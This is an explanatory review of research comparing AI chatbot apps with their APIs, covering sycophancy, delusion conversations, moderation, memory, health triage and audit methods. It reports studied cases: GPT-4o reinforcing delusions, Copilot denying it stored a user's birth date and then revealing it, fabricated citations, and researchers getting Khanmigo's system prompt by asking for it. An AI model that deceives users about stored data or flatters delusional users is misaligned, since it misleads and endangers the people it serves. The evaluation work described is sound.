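In the second attempt, the team varied the API's settings for randomness and reasoning effort in four models. Changing the randomness made no significant difference in any of eight comparisons. Changing the reasoning effort made a significant difference in one of eight, where GPT-5.4's score on HellaSwag changed by 2.2 points. To save money and time, the team ran these checks only on BBQ and HellaSwag. The largest gaps were on AITA and WinoGrande, so the checks don't settle whether ChatGPT gave GPT-5.4 too little reasoning on WinoGrande.

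### How far the Stanford result goes

The study's most serious limitation, which the team itself stresses, is that it could not confirm that any app model was the same as the API model it was compared with. The team matched them by name and by the companies' documentation. If a company ran a cheaper variant in its app under the same name, the study would have recorded similar gaps.

The choice of tests also biases the result towards the API. Wang and colleagues chose general tests on which the models score near the maximum, because a drop is then easy to see. But when a model already gets 99% right, almost any change to its answers will make a right one wrong, so an app that was merely different would look worse. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the API also led on AA-Omniscience, where the average score of about 50% left plenty of room to improve.

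The team tested one subscription plan per company: Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and ChatGPT Enterprise. ChatGPT Enterprise is for organisations, so its results may not hold for the free and Plus accounts that most individuals have. The questions were exam items, some preceded by 25 worked examples, which is not how people write to a chatbot. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 halfway through the testing, so newer systems had begun to replace the tested ones before testing ended.

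### Conversations about delusions

In 2025 OpenAI appeared to offer a solution to the matching problem. Two of its endpoints (API addresses for particular models), chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, were supposed to lead to the models that ChatGPT was using, as was the later "chat-latest" label. Kirgis and colleagues took the two endpoints to be stand-ins for the app that researchers could use to evaluate ChatGPT's behaviour at scale. They then checked whether the endpoints behaved like the app.

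They ran their 14 SpiralBench scenarios on both models and both surfaces, making 56 conversations. In one scenario, the user opens by saying that they have slept two hours and that lifts are stopping at the floors they think of. Other scenarios concern vaccine contracts, UFOs and control of the weather. Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, played a trusting user who was willing to be led into delusion but would not steer the conversation there.

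Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushing back, calming the user, steering towards safer subjects and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances.

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. Its harmful behaviours averaged 12.7 points a turn through the API and 7.4 in the app, while its protective behaviours averaged 0.3 and 2.4. It suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 tended to do better through the API, averaging 1.95 points of harmful behaviour compared with 2.26 in the app, and 5.05 points of protective behaviour compared with 3.22.

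Each group had only 14 conversations, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap in GPT-4o's harmful behaviour, which is 5.3 points with a margin of error of about 3.9. For GPT-5, the difference in harmful behaviour is smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "slightly worse in the app" could easily be chance. The difference in GPT-5's protective behaviour is larger but still not conclusive. The graders often disagreed about individual replies (their scores correlated at only 0.41), but the overall pattern was the same whichever person graded them, and also when GPT-5 did.

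Even so, harmful behaviour fell more than sixfold from GPT-4o to GPT-5 through the API but only about threefold in ChatGPT, so anyone who compared the two models only through the API would have overestimated OpenAI's progress.

Routing is a plausible cause. Around that time OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the API did the same. A mixture of replies from the two models would explain why GPT-4o's score in the app fell between the API scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5. But routing does not explain why the gap between the app and the API narrowed as the conversations went on and had almost closed after the fifteenth turn, since a router that detects distress should have been more likely to switch models by then. Different instructions or fine-tuning in the app could also produce the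 overall difference.

Another weakness of the stand-ins was that results from the same endpoint could change within two months. SpiralBench's test of gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, found roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 openers through the same endpoint in early October, protective behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. GPT-5 graded the replies both times. Scores for chatgpt-4o-latest hardly moved, so a change in the test itself is unlikely to explain the reversal.

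Presumably OpenAI had pointed the endpoint at a newer model, as the word "latest" allows. If ChatGPT changed at the same time, the endpoint was tracking the app as intended. The August tests used only the API, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT changed. Either way, a paper that reported "GPT-5" results from August without a version identifier (a label for the exact model and product configuration that produced an answer) would have described behaviour that was gone by October.

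### Is the app stricter?

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the common belief that companies apply stricter filters in their apps than in their APIs because far more people see the apps. The team used 100 sensitive statements about religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and subjects such as violence and drugs. Some were ordinary questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square, while others expressed hatred or asked for help with a crime. The team sent them to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash during one week in October 2025. It tried to automate the websites but failed, so a researcher entered the statements by hand.

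The team then asked which of the two replies was more moderated, meaning more restricted or filtered. Two authors judged every pair together, and two AI models each judged every pair separately. The table gives counts out of 100 statements.

| Judge | Gemini: app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
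| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps are consistently stricter, because every row of their results shows the app as stricter. But the human judges saw no difference in 90 of the Gemini pairs and 96 of the ChatGPT pairs, and a six-to-four split could be chance. GPT-4o's counts are also compatible with chance. Only Claude's counts are not, and its judgments of the ChatGPT pairs matched the human judges' only 14% of the time.

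A fourth judge makes the results even less consistent. The team had trained a small classifier to label each reply as moderated or not, without seeing the other reply in the pair. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's app replies as moderated and 26% of its API replies. For Gemini the pattern was reversed, with 78% in the app and 89% through the API. Combining the two companies hides this reversal, giving 82% for the apps and 58% for the APIs.

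Reply length, which can be measured without a judge, clearly differed between the app and the API. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long in the app (2,752 characters on average, against 1,389), while Gemini's were a third longer through the API. This may partly explain why the judges disagree. Longer replies have more room for warnings and caveats, which one judge may treat as moderation and another as ordinary care. How to treat these warnings and caveats was the most common source of disagreement in the cases where the judges were furthest apart.

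The study acknowledges that it included no harmless questions, which would have helped to separate strictness from a general habit of hedging. It also gave the API an extra instruction as a system prompt but put the same instruction in the user message in the app, and models can treat the two differently. The evidence that apps are stricter is therefore thin. The study better supports the narrower claim that the same question gets noticeably different replies in the app and through the API.

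### Different sources for the same question

The clearest differences appear when the system searches the web. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt, Liebig et al., 2025) compared the sources that ChatGPT gave for news questions on its website and through the API. The team, from the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks in German-speaking countries, according to The Decoder. One aim was to find out whether ChatGPT favours publishers that have licensing agreements with OpenAI.

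One such publisher is Axel Springer, which owns the German news sites welt.de and bild.de. Together they made up about 13% of all references on the ChatGPT website, but only 2% through the API. Welt.de was the most cited source on the website and ranked 61st through the API. The API relied on encyclopaedias such as Wikipedia, which supplied almost 15% of its citations, and on little-known specialist sites. Public broadcasters provided 34.6% of the sources on the website and 12.2% through the API.

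An auditor who had looked for favouritism through the API would have found almost none. The licence may not have caused the difference, however. The website also tracked mainstream popularity more closely than the API did, and both Springer sites have large audiences in Germany, so a search system that prefers popular outlets could produce a similar list. OpenAI has not explained the gap. Whatever the cause, only the app results are evidence of what ChatGPT showed its readers in Germany.

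Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, found a similar pattern in shopping advice. They submitted 117 product recommendation requests written by real users to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, three times each, and sent the same request to the matching API a fraction of a second after each website answered. On average, 12.0% of the websites ChatGPT cited in either answer appeared in both, compared with 14.8% for Gemini. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of the Gemini pairs, the two answers cited none of the same websites.

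ChatGPT also changes its sources when someone asks the same question twice. Repeated requests on the website shared 26.0% of their sources, and repeated API requests shared 37.9%. The overlap between the website and the API was less than half of what repetition alone would produce. Gemini's figures were similar.

The kinds of source also differed. ChatGPT cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often through the API, and technology magazines more often on its website. YouTube was 44 percentage points more likely to appear in an answer from Gemini's API than in one from its website. These tests used logged-out sessions, which are closer to casual use than the Stanford team's paid accounts. However, the logged-out ChatGPT page doesn't show which model is answering. When asked, ChatGPT gave the name of the model the team was using in the API, but nobody outside OpenAI could verify that.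 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences to the access method alone.

### No consistent direction

The studies clearly show that apps and APIs differ, but not which is better in general. In the Stanford tests, the apps were slightly less accurate and usually more sycophantic. In the conversations about delusions, GPT-4o was clearly safer in the app than through the API, while GPT-5 may have been a little less safe in the app. The apps may also moderate more, depending on who judges. In the news study, which is better may depend on whether a reader prefers the website's established outlets or the API's encyclopaedias.

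Even two studies of the same trait, sycophancy, found different gaps between app and API. Wang and colleagues found much more sycophancy in most of the apps than through the API. Kirgis and colleagues found slightly less in the app for GPT-4o (1.66 points a turn, against 1.98 through the API) and almost no difference for GPT-5. The models, dates and definitions all differed, so neither result refutes the other. But because the gap varies this much, an evaluator cannot correct an API score by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

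The studies probably also overstate how much apps and APIs differ in everyday use, because most of the researchers chose subjects where they expected the product layers to matter. On school science, the apps and APIs were less than half a point apart. API tests are usually close enough for questions about a model's knowledge, but they are much less reliable for questions about how a product treats people or which sources it shows them.

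### Separating the product from the model

These studies cannot show whether the product layers changed the behaviour of one model or the app was running a different model. If the product layers changed the behaviour, the API results still describe the underlying model, even though the company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. If the app runs a different model, the API tests measured a model that app users don't get, and evaluators would have to start again.

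Separating the effect of the model from that of the product layers would require up to four sets of answers, from the API's model and the app's model, each with and without the layers. Outsiders can get only two of these. The ordinary API provides its model without the layers, and the app provides its model with them. All five studies had to compare these two sets, so any difference they found could come from the model, the layers, or both.

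The Stanford team tried to approximate the third set, the API's model with the app's layers, by using circulated system prompts. Another team had tried something similar for Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, by comparing it with a replica built on GPT-4o mini. The fourth set, the app's model without its layers, is roughly what OpenAI said it offered with gpt-5-chat-latest, but users of that endpoint had to rely on the company's claim that the models matched.

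Outsiders can still look for clues to why an app's answers differ from the API's. If the app's answers to one question fall into two distinct groups, a router is a likely cause. If some runs are good throughout and others bad throughout, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.4 on WinoGrande, something changed between runs. A consistent shift in every answer could equally well come from a system prompt or a different model.

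The company could quickly identify the cause of a gap. A version identifier on each reply would show whether the app and the API were running the same model. If they were, any remaining gap would have to come from the layers or from how the company runs the model. Staff could remove the layers one at a time to find which was responsible, as xAI did after the Grok episode. Kirgis and colleagues ask only for an API that reproduces the app's behaviour as faithfully as possible. Such a research endpoint would not reveal the cause of a gap, but evaluators would have less need to know the cause if they could test the product itself at scale.

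## How do outsiders test an app that has no API?

Without an API, testers have to start from what ordinary users have: a chat window, an account, a history of past conversations and sometimes a device that runs the model itself. Researchers have used all of these, and their methods differ in how many answers they can collect and how closely those answers match what users see.

### Typing the questions by hand

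Epoch AI tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on FrontierMath, its own set of 350 mathematics problems ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. Four employees entered all the problems into the Gemini app over several days. For each problem, they saved the full reply, copied the final answer into a Python file for automatic grading, and took a screenshot to show that Deep Think was on. A colleague checked the screenshots. The team also set Gemini not to store the conversations or train on them, because FrontierMath is only useful while its problems stay private.

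The app never returned a reply to nine problems, though the testers tried up to ten times. On 19 others, the reply was not in a form the grading software could use, for example because the app displayed two copies of the code and neither pasted cleanly. Nine of those 19 replies clearly contained the right answer, so Epoch counted them as correct. Eight of the nine were in the benchmark's three easier tiers, where they raised Deep Think's score from about 26% to a record 29%. Without them, Deep Think would have been just below GPT-5, which scored 27% through the API on its high reasoning setting, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025).

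Epoch's decision was reasonable, since it had asked for Python only for its own convenience. But it shows how much a hand-run score can depend on the testers' judgment. In Epoch's usual API tests, the model submits its answer through a dedicated tool, so testers have fewer such decisions to make.

People testing an app by hand can also follow up on an odd reply. Epoch asked the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili to try Deep Think on eight problems from his own research. On six of them, the model cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result. FrontierMath, which grades only the final answer, would not have counted those citations as errors.

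All this takes paid staff time. Google commissioned the evaluation, although Epoch kept editorial control. Few outside groups could spare four people to test a feature that might change within months.

### What six correct answers out of 48 can show

Epoch also tested GPT-5 Pro on the hardest part of FrontierMath, called Tier 4, by typing the problems into ChatGPT. Tier 4 has 50 research-level problems, two of which are public, so the test used the other 48. GPT-5 Pro reached the API soon afterwards, and Epoch ran the problems again there. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems in the app and six through the API, or eight different problems in all, so it solved only four of them both times.

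Six out of 48 is 12.5%, but with so few problems the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.9% to 24.7%, using the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples. GPT-5 Pro beat Deep Think by one problem on this test, a difference Epoch rightly called statistically insignificant. The average gap of 3.4 points that Wang and colleagues found between app and API would be far too small to detect with this test.

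Narrowing the interval to about three points either side would take roughly 470 problems (1.96² × 0.125 × 0.875 ÷ 0.03²), ten times as many as Tier 4 has. Running the same 48 problems again would reduce the effect of the model's randomness, but the score would still depend on which 48 problems Epoch chose.

GPT-5 Pro's app and API runs had four of six solved problems in common, or 67%. Chance is a good enough explanation for the mismatch, so it doesn't show that the app and the API behave differently. When Epoch ran GPT-5 repeatedly through the API on the easier tiers, the model solved 85 problems in one run and 101 in at least one of two runs. If each run solved 85, they had 69 in common, or 81%. One more shared problem would have brought GPT-5 Pro's overlap to 83%. The app run also used a simple prompt and could search the web, while the API run used Epoch's standard testing software.

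A single run is also a poor measure of what a model can do at its best. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in the easier tiers in one run, but solved 46% at least once over 32 runs. Epoch ran Deep Think only once, and 31 more runs by hand would have taken months. ChatGPT agent also had no API, but OpenAI ran it 16 times and Epoch graded the answers. The agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, probably because it could search the web. Outsiders would have struggled to find this out without OpenAI's help.

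### Letting software do the typing

A program that controls a web browser can type the questions and save the replies. Wang and colleagues released an open-source tool that opens a clean copy of Chrome for each run, with no cookies or history. If a site reports that it has received too many requests, the tool waits two hours.

Software saves labour, but the rate at which it can send questions is still limited. Running the Stanford study's full set of 28,659 questions five times would take 143,295 queries. At the team's limit of 150 every three hours, that is about 119 days in a single stream. Five runs of the condensed set of 858 questions would take 4,290 queries, or about 3.6 days. A person who spent one minute on each query would need almost 2,400 hours for five runs of the full set, which is more than a year of full-time work.

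Testers can run several streams at once, but each may need its own subscription, and more traffic makes bot detection more likely. With three further tests and seven systems, the Stanford design required about 51,000 answers from the apps. Collecting them took about eleven weeks, even though the systems ran in parallel.

The condensed set consists of questions chosen for how much they reveal about a model's overall score, so it works well for ranking models but poorly for finding rare failures. If an app gives a dangerous answer to one question in 5,000, a set of 858 will probably miss it.

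*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) studied what chatbots remember about their users. It used browser automation because the companies' APIs do not include long-term memory. A researcher logged in to each account by hand and solved the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and then the software took over.

Each site needed its own workaround. Gemini displays its replies gradually, so the software kept reading the page until two readings matched. Replika, a companion app, rejected pasted text, so the software had to type one character at a time. The team collected about 3,800 conversations in some 400 hours of running time. The work took two months because of usage limits and other constraints.

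The team chose nine products but finished with five. Grok's bot detection made automated testing unreliable, and the free version of Mistral's chatbot allowed only about 25 messages a day. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped long-term memory during the study. Grok and Mistral's chatbot were left out because of restrictions on use that are unrelated to how safely they handle memories, so the published results don't cover the products with the strictest limits.

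Browser automation also works only on websites, so neither of these tools can show, for example, how a phone app handles a spoken conversation. The software can also suddenly stop working if the page is redesigned.

### Accounts for people who do not exist

Some behaviour appears only when an app has information about the user. Researchers study this by creating test accounts that each imitate a certain kind of user.

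Jarin and colleagues invented two people and gave each about 83 personal details, from age and job to illnesses and bank data. They chose rare but believable values that a chatbot was unlikely to guess or know from training. If a chatbot later produced one, it had almost certainly taken it from the account. The researchers then used the accounts to reveal the details in conversations about everyday tasks, complete with typing errors. In a second version, the invented users pasted in documents that happened to contain words such as "remember".

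The researchers then questioned each chatbot in a new chat with all memory switched on, again after deleting the chat history, and a third time after deleting everything and waiting 48 hours. Some questions were direct ("Do you remember my...?"), while others hid the request in a task or an urgent story. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, denied having stored a user's date of birth when asked directly but revealed it in response to a disguised request, so asking only the direct question would have led to the wrong conclusion.

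This design works well because the researchers know exactly what they put in and can recognise it when it comes out. That also made the replies easy to grade. Two people labelled 500 replies and agreed almost every time, and the AI model that graded the rest matched their labels in 99% of cases.

The study can show that a chatbot can keep and reveal a detail, but not how often this happens to real people. Its two invented users, who have free accounts and disclose dozens of facts in a few weeks, are not a representative sample. The method also can't easily show which other signals affect an answer, such as the test account's location, device or payment plan.

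### Building a copy

When the real app is too slow to test, outsiders can audit a replica instead. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) uses both approaches to test whether Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, serves people less well if they write in a dialect such as African American or Singaporean English.

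For their main audit, the researchers took shopping questions that Amazon had published, converted them into five dialects with a tool based on linguists' data, and added variants without punctuation or with typing errors. They entered all 720 versions in the Amazon phone app by hand.

The clearest failure came when a question about a specific product left out the verb "to be", as is common in African American and Singaporean English. Given questions like "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed 25 times out of 36, searching for other products instead of answering. When the verb was included ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), it answered wrongly 6 times out of 108.

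For the replica audit, the team gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The team could not confirm that the prompt was genuine, and Amazon has said that Rufus runs on a model it built itself, so the copy used the wrong model and perhaps the wrong instructions. But the copy was faster to test, which let the team use 1,620 prompts. It matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, for example by asking for clarification. Like Rufus, the copy did worse with minority dialects.

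That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated chatbots that each express uncertainty in 5% of replies would agree about 90% of the time by chance. More importantly, the copy had no access to Amazon's product catalogue, so the researchers could not check whether its answers were correct. Testing the copy also could not have revealed the study's most useful finding, that Rufus answers a question about one jacket by showing other jackets.

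Harvey and colleagues call Rufus a poor candidate for copying. They advise auditors to test the real product if they have the resources. A copy makes sense only if auditors know the underlying model, can use it through an API and have the system prompt. Auditors who use a copy should not grade anything that depends on a safeguard they cannot reproduce, and they should check the copy against a small manual test of the original.

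Khanmigo, an online tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, was a better candidate for copying. Khan Academy had named the OpenAI model behind it, and in October 2024 the researchers got what looked like its system prompt by asking the tutor for it. But Khanmigo used a calculator for arithmetic, so an auditor would have had to ignore any sums that a copy without one got wrong.

A copy of the app is most useful for experiments that the real product does not allow, such as changing only the system prompt to see what happens. The result suggests what may cause a problem in the real app, but someone still has to confirm it there.

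### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can ask real users for their records instead of inventing users. ChatGPT lets people download their whole history, and European data protection law (the GDPR) gives them a right to a copy of their personal data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes collecting records from 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants.

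In the largest of these donation studies, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated 202,590 conversations from more than three years of use. Before each upload, a program on the user's computer removed names, email addresses and similar details. The researchers identified 15,555 conversations about health and had an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies. Gemini rated about one in five of them as high-risk.

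Donated records contain real questions, answered with all the product layers active. Because the researchers sent nothing to ChatGPT, rate limits and bot detection did not affect them. The records also include information that the chat window may not show. Each conversation in the health study came with the name of the model that had answered, which testers using the app often cannot determine. The name is useful but does not fully identify the version, since OpenAI can change the model's instructions or safeguards without renaming it.

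*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das et al., 2026) used these hidden records to study memory. Whenever ChatGPT saves something about a user, the downloaded history contains an entry from an internal tool. The team found 2,050 such entries in the files of 80 people from the 300-person collection, and traced each one to the message that had caused it. Only 84 of those messages, or 4%, contained a request to remember or forget something. The team identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so it may have missed some with unusual wording, but not enough to explain the imbalance. Test prompts could not have measured how often ChatGPT saves things without being asked in real use.

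The main drawback is that researchers cannot control who donates or what donors ask. People who sell their chat history are unlikely to be typical, and they may first delete the conversations that matter most. The health study's participants were crowdworkers, mostly young, male and based in India or Pakistan. Its ratings came from an AI model rather than a doctor, and they measure the risk of harm, not actual harm.

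The researchers also can't repeat a conversation under different conditions. If a newer model's replies look worse, the model may be worse, or people may have begun to ask it harder questions. Studies of donated conversations also lag behind the app. The health study's last conversations date from February 2026, but the paper appeared in October, when ChatGPT was already using newer models.

So far the method favours one product. A companion paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), explains that the team chose ChatGPT because its built-in export gives users a complete, dated history. People who mainly use Gemini or an assistant inside WhatsApp do not appear in the data.

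### Models that run on the user's own device

Some AI features have no chat window. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on newer iPhones, iPads and Macs, summarises notifications, messages and emails automatically. Part of the work happens on the device, using a model that is very small by current standards, with about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But Apple (2025) released a developer framework that gives other companies' apps "direct access" to this model.

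AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology companies, wrote an app that used the framework. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes how the researchers invented 200 news stories and produced four versions of each, changing only the main character's ethnicity. The model summarised each version ten times, giving 8,000 summaries in total. It mentioned the ethnicity of white characters in 53% of summaries, compared with 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian characters.

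In a second test, the team wrote more than 70,000 short texts about two people with different jobs, each with a "he" or "she" that could refer to either person. A faithful summary would leave this ambiguous. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that the model assigned the pronoun to one of the two people 77% of the time, and that 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. Random guessing would match the stereotype about half the time, so the bias is real but moderate. The more serious fault is that the model so often chose a person without evidence.

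At the Stanford team's pace, 70,000 queries to a chat app would have taken 58 days. Running the model locally avoids that limit. It also removes much of the doubt about which model the tester is using, because Apple says its framework gives access to the on-device model at the core of Apple Intelligence.

However, the framework does not provide the finished notification feature, so AI Forensics tested the right model but had to ask it for summaries itself. Apple may use different instructions or filters when it summarises a real message. AppleInsider suggests that the results are closest to what people would see in other companies' messaging apps, and reports AI Forensics' caution that its texts were artificial. Real messages contain fewer sentences in which "she" could be either the surgeon or the nurse, so the 77% figure measures how the model handles such sentences, not how often users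 receive a wrong summary.

Apple has since introduced AFM 3, a new generation of models. It had published no benchmark results for them when *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) described their launch, and the February figures may not apply to them. A tester who kept a phone without updating it could presumably repeat the original experiment, which is impossible when the model runs on a company's servers. But most capabilities released without an API do run on servers, so this method does not work for ChatGPT Health or Deep Think.

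### Five barriers to testing health chatbots

A team of doctors and researchers tried to find out whether health chatbots treat some patients differently from others or tell patients what they want to hear (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, *Testing the Black Box*, 2026). They created simulated patients who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about subjects such as vaccination into conversations, but they ran into five barriers.

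| Barrier | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Question design | Factual questions got much the same answer for every user. Sycophancy may emerge only over a longer conversation, for example when a patient keeps playing down chest pain. |
| User profiles | Companies do not disclose whether location, cookies, past chats or the payment plan affect an answer, and testers cannot always return to a clean starting point. |
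| Technical access | Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restrict large tests in a browser, while an API may leave out the behaviour in question. |
| Judging criteria | A reply can be accurate and still reassure someone too much. Human graders apply different standards, and AI graders may share the chatbot's taste for agreeable answers. |
| Silent change over time | Companies change models, instructions and safeguards without detailed notice, so others cannot reliably repeat a study. |

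The paper lists the obstacles the team met. It gives no scores or counts and does not name the chatbots the team tried, so it provides no measured evidence that any of them flatters patients or treats some patients worse than others. The list is useful because it matches what other teams found independently.

Some of these barriers are lower than the paper implies. Researchers already know how to write long conversations that give a chatbot repeated chances to go wrong, as Kirgis and colleagues did in their study of delusions. Browser automation is slow, but it gets past the technical limits for some products.

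Judging the replies is harder, and how hard depends on what is being tested. Graders rarely disagree about whether a reply contains a planted date of birth. They disagree much more often about behaviour such as sycophancy, as they did in the study of delusions. A test of such behaviour therefore needs far more replies, and more graders, than a test of memory.

The barrier around user profiles is the hardest to overcome. Jarin and colleagues avoided it by planting a fact and looking for it later, but Gorijavolu and colleagues wanted to know whether any of a dozen possible signals had changed the tone of an answer. Testing each signal separately would require pairs of accounts that differ only in that signal, and enough repeated answers from each pair to rule out chance. A researcher who doesn't know which signals the company uses could spend months on the wrong ones. Gorijavolu and colleagues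 ask companies to disclose the categories of signal that can affect health answers, which would shorten the search without revealing how the product works.

Outsiders can at least detect changes that a company doesn't announce. A tester could put the same hundred questions to an app every day, which would take two hours a day at the Stanford team's pace, and watch for a sudden shift in the answers. Wang and colleagues designed their tool partly for this kind of continuous monitoring. The answers would show roughly when the app changed, but the tester would still have to ask the company what it had changed.

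## What has testing through apps found about health advice, memory, companions, search and generated media?

In the best-known outside test of a health chatbot, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, simply typed a fixed set of questions into ChatGPT Health through its website. OpenAI opened the product to a limited group of users on 7 January 2026, six months before its general launch in the US, and the researchers began testing it two days later.

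### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the product handles triage, which means deciding how soon someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The team then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether the prompt included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. That made 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 prompts. The team entered each prompt in a new chat and finished in three days.

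Every prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had already used clinical guidelines to decide which levels were correct. They accepted two neighbouring levels for half of the descriptions. The table covers the other half, for which they accepted only one.

| Correct advice | Descriptions | Responses | Share that ChatGPT Health got right |
|---|---|---|---|
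| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health's errors with minor complaints were mostly harmless. It told people to book an appointment, but never sent any of them to an emergency department. However, it told 33 of the 64 emergency patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is the source of the widely reported figure of 52%.

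The figure comes from four descriptions of two illnesses. One illness, an asthma attack that an inhaler had not relieved, accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot told patients with ketoacidosis to go to hospital in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it didn't. All five errors came from the description that included laboratory results. One response called the patient's potassium and creatinine levels "reassuring", so the extra information may have made the advice worse.

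Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. Including these with the first group lowers the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure measures how often real users get dangerous advice, since that depends on which emergencies they have. The results suggest that the product recognised dramatic illnesses and underrated those that become dangerous as they progress.

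In borderline cases, the misleading remarks raised the share of responses with a changed triage level from 3.3% to 13.3%, although 30 of the 32 changed responses were still medically acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

### The missing crisis banner

Part of the study was possible only through the ChatGPT app, which can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US crisis line when it detects a risk of suicide. The banner is part of the app, so someone who sends the same words to a model through an API should not expect to see it.

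The team tested the banner with seven cases of suicidal thoughts, again with two versions of each case and 16 variants of each version, for 224 responses. It appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions. In one case, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. In both versions, the written advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

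Someone in that state is unlikely to paste in a thyroid test. But ChatGPT Health invites people to connect their medical records, so test results could enter such a conversation without the user typing them. The study did not include connected records, and an obvious next test is whether they would also suppress the banner.

### Did the exam format cause the errors?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", because health conversations in ChatGPT do not typically resemble those in the study. The prompts did resemble an exam. They required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and a confidence score, and barred it from asking questions.

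*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined this objection. The group, based in Australia, could not use ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. They instead gave the 60 descriptions, without the added obstacles and remarks, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through APIs. They also had an AI model rewrite each description in a patient's voice, and a doctor checked that the facts and the urgency had not changed. Two AI models then sorted the free-text replies into the original four levels.

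The results below are for the four emergency descriptions.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Rated below "emergency department now" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence score | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice | One letter | 20.8% |

The free-text answers scored worst, mostly because of how they were scored, although OpenAI's objection implies that natural conversation should give better results. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis patient without test results advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. A patient who followed this advice might well have reached hospital the same evening. But the AI judges had to ignore conditional advice, so they often classed such replies as "24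 to 48 hours". None of the free-text answers was classed as less urgent than that.

An earlier experiment by the same group had suggested the opposite. In the group's own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. The group first concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but withdrew that general claim after the larger replication. It now holds that the answer format can greatly raise or lower the error rate.

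The dispute is partly medical. The doctor who reviewed a sample of replies disagreed with the original study's judgment that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department at once. If that doctor is right, most of the 33 "missed emergencies" were defensible. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that no experienced clinician would delay care for these patients. One doctor's review cannot settle the question, but a larger panel of emergency physicians could do so inexpensively.

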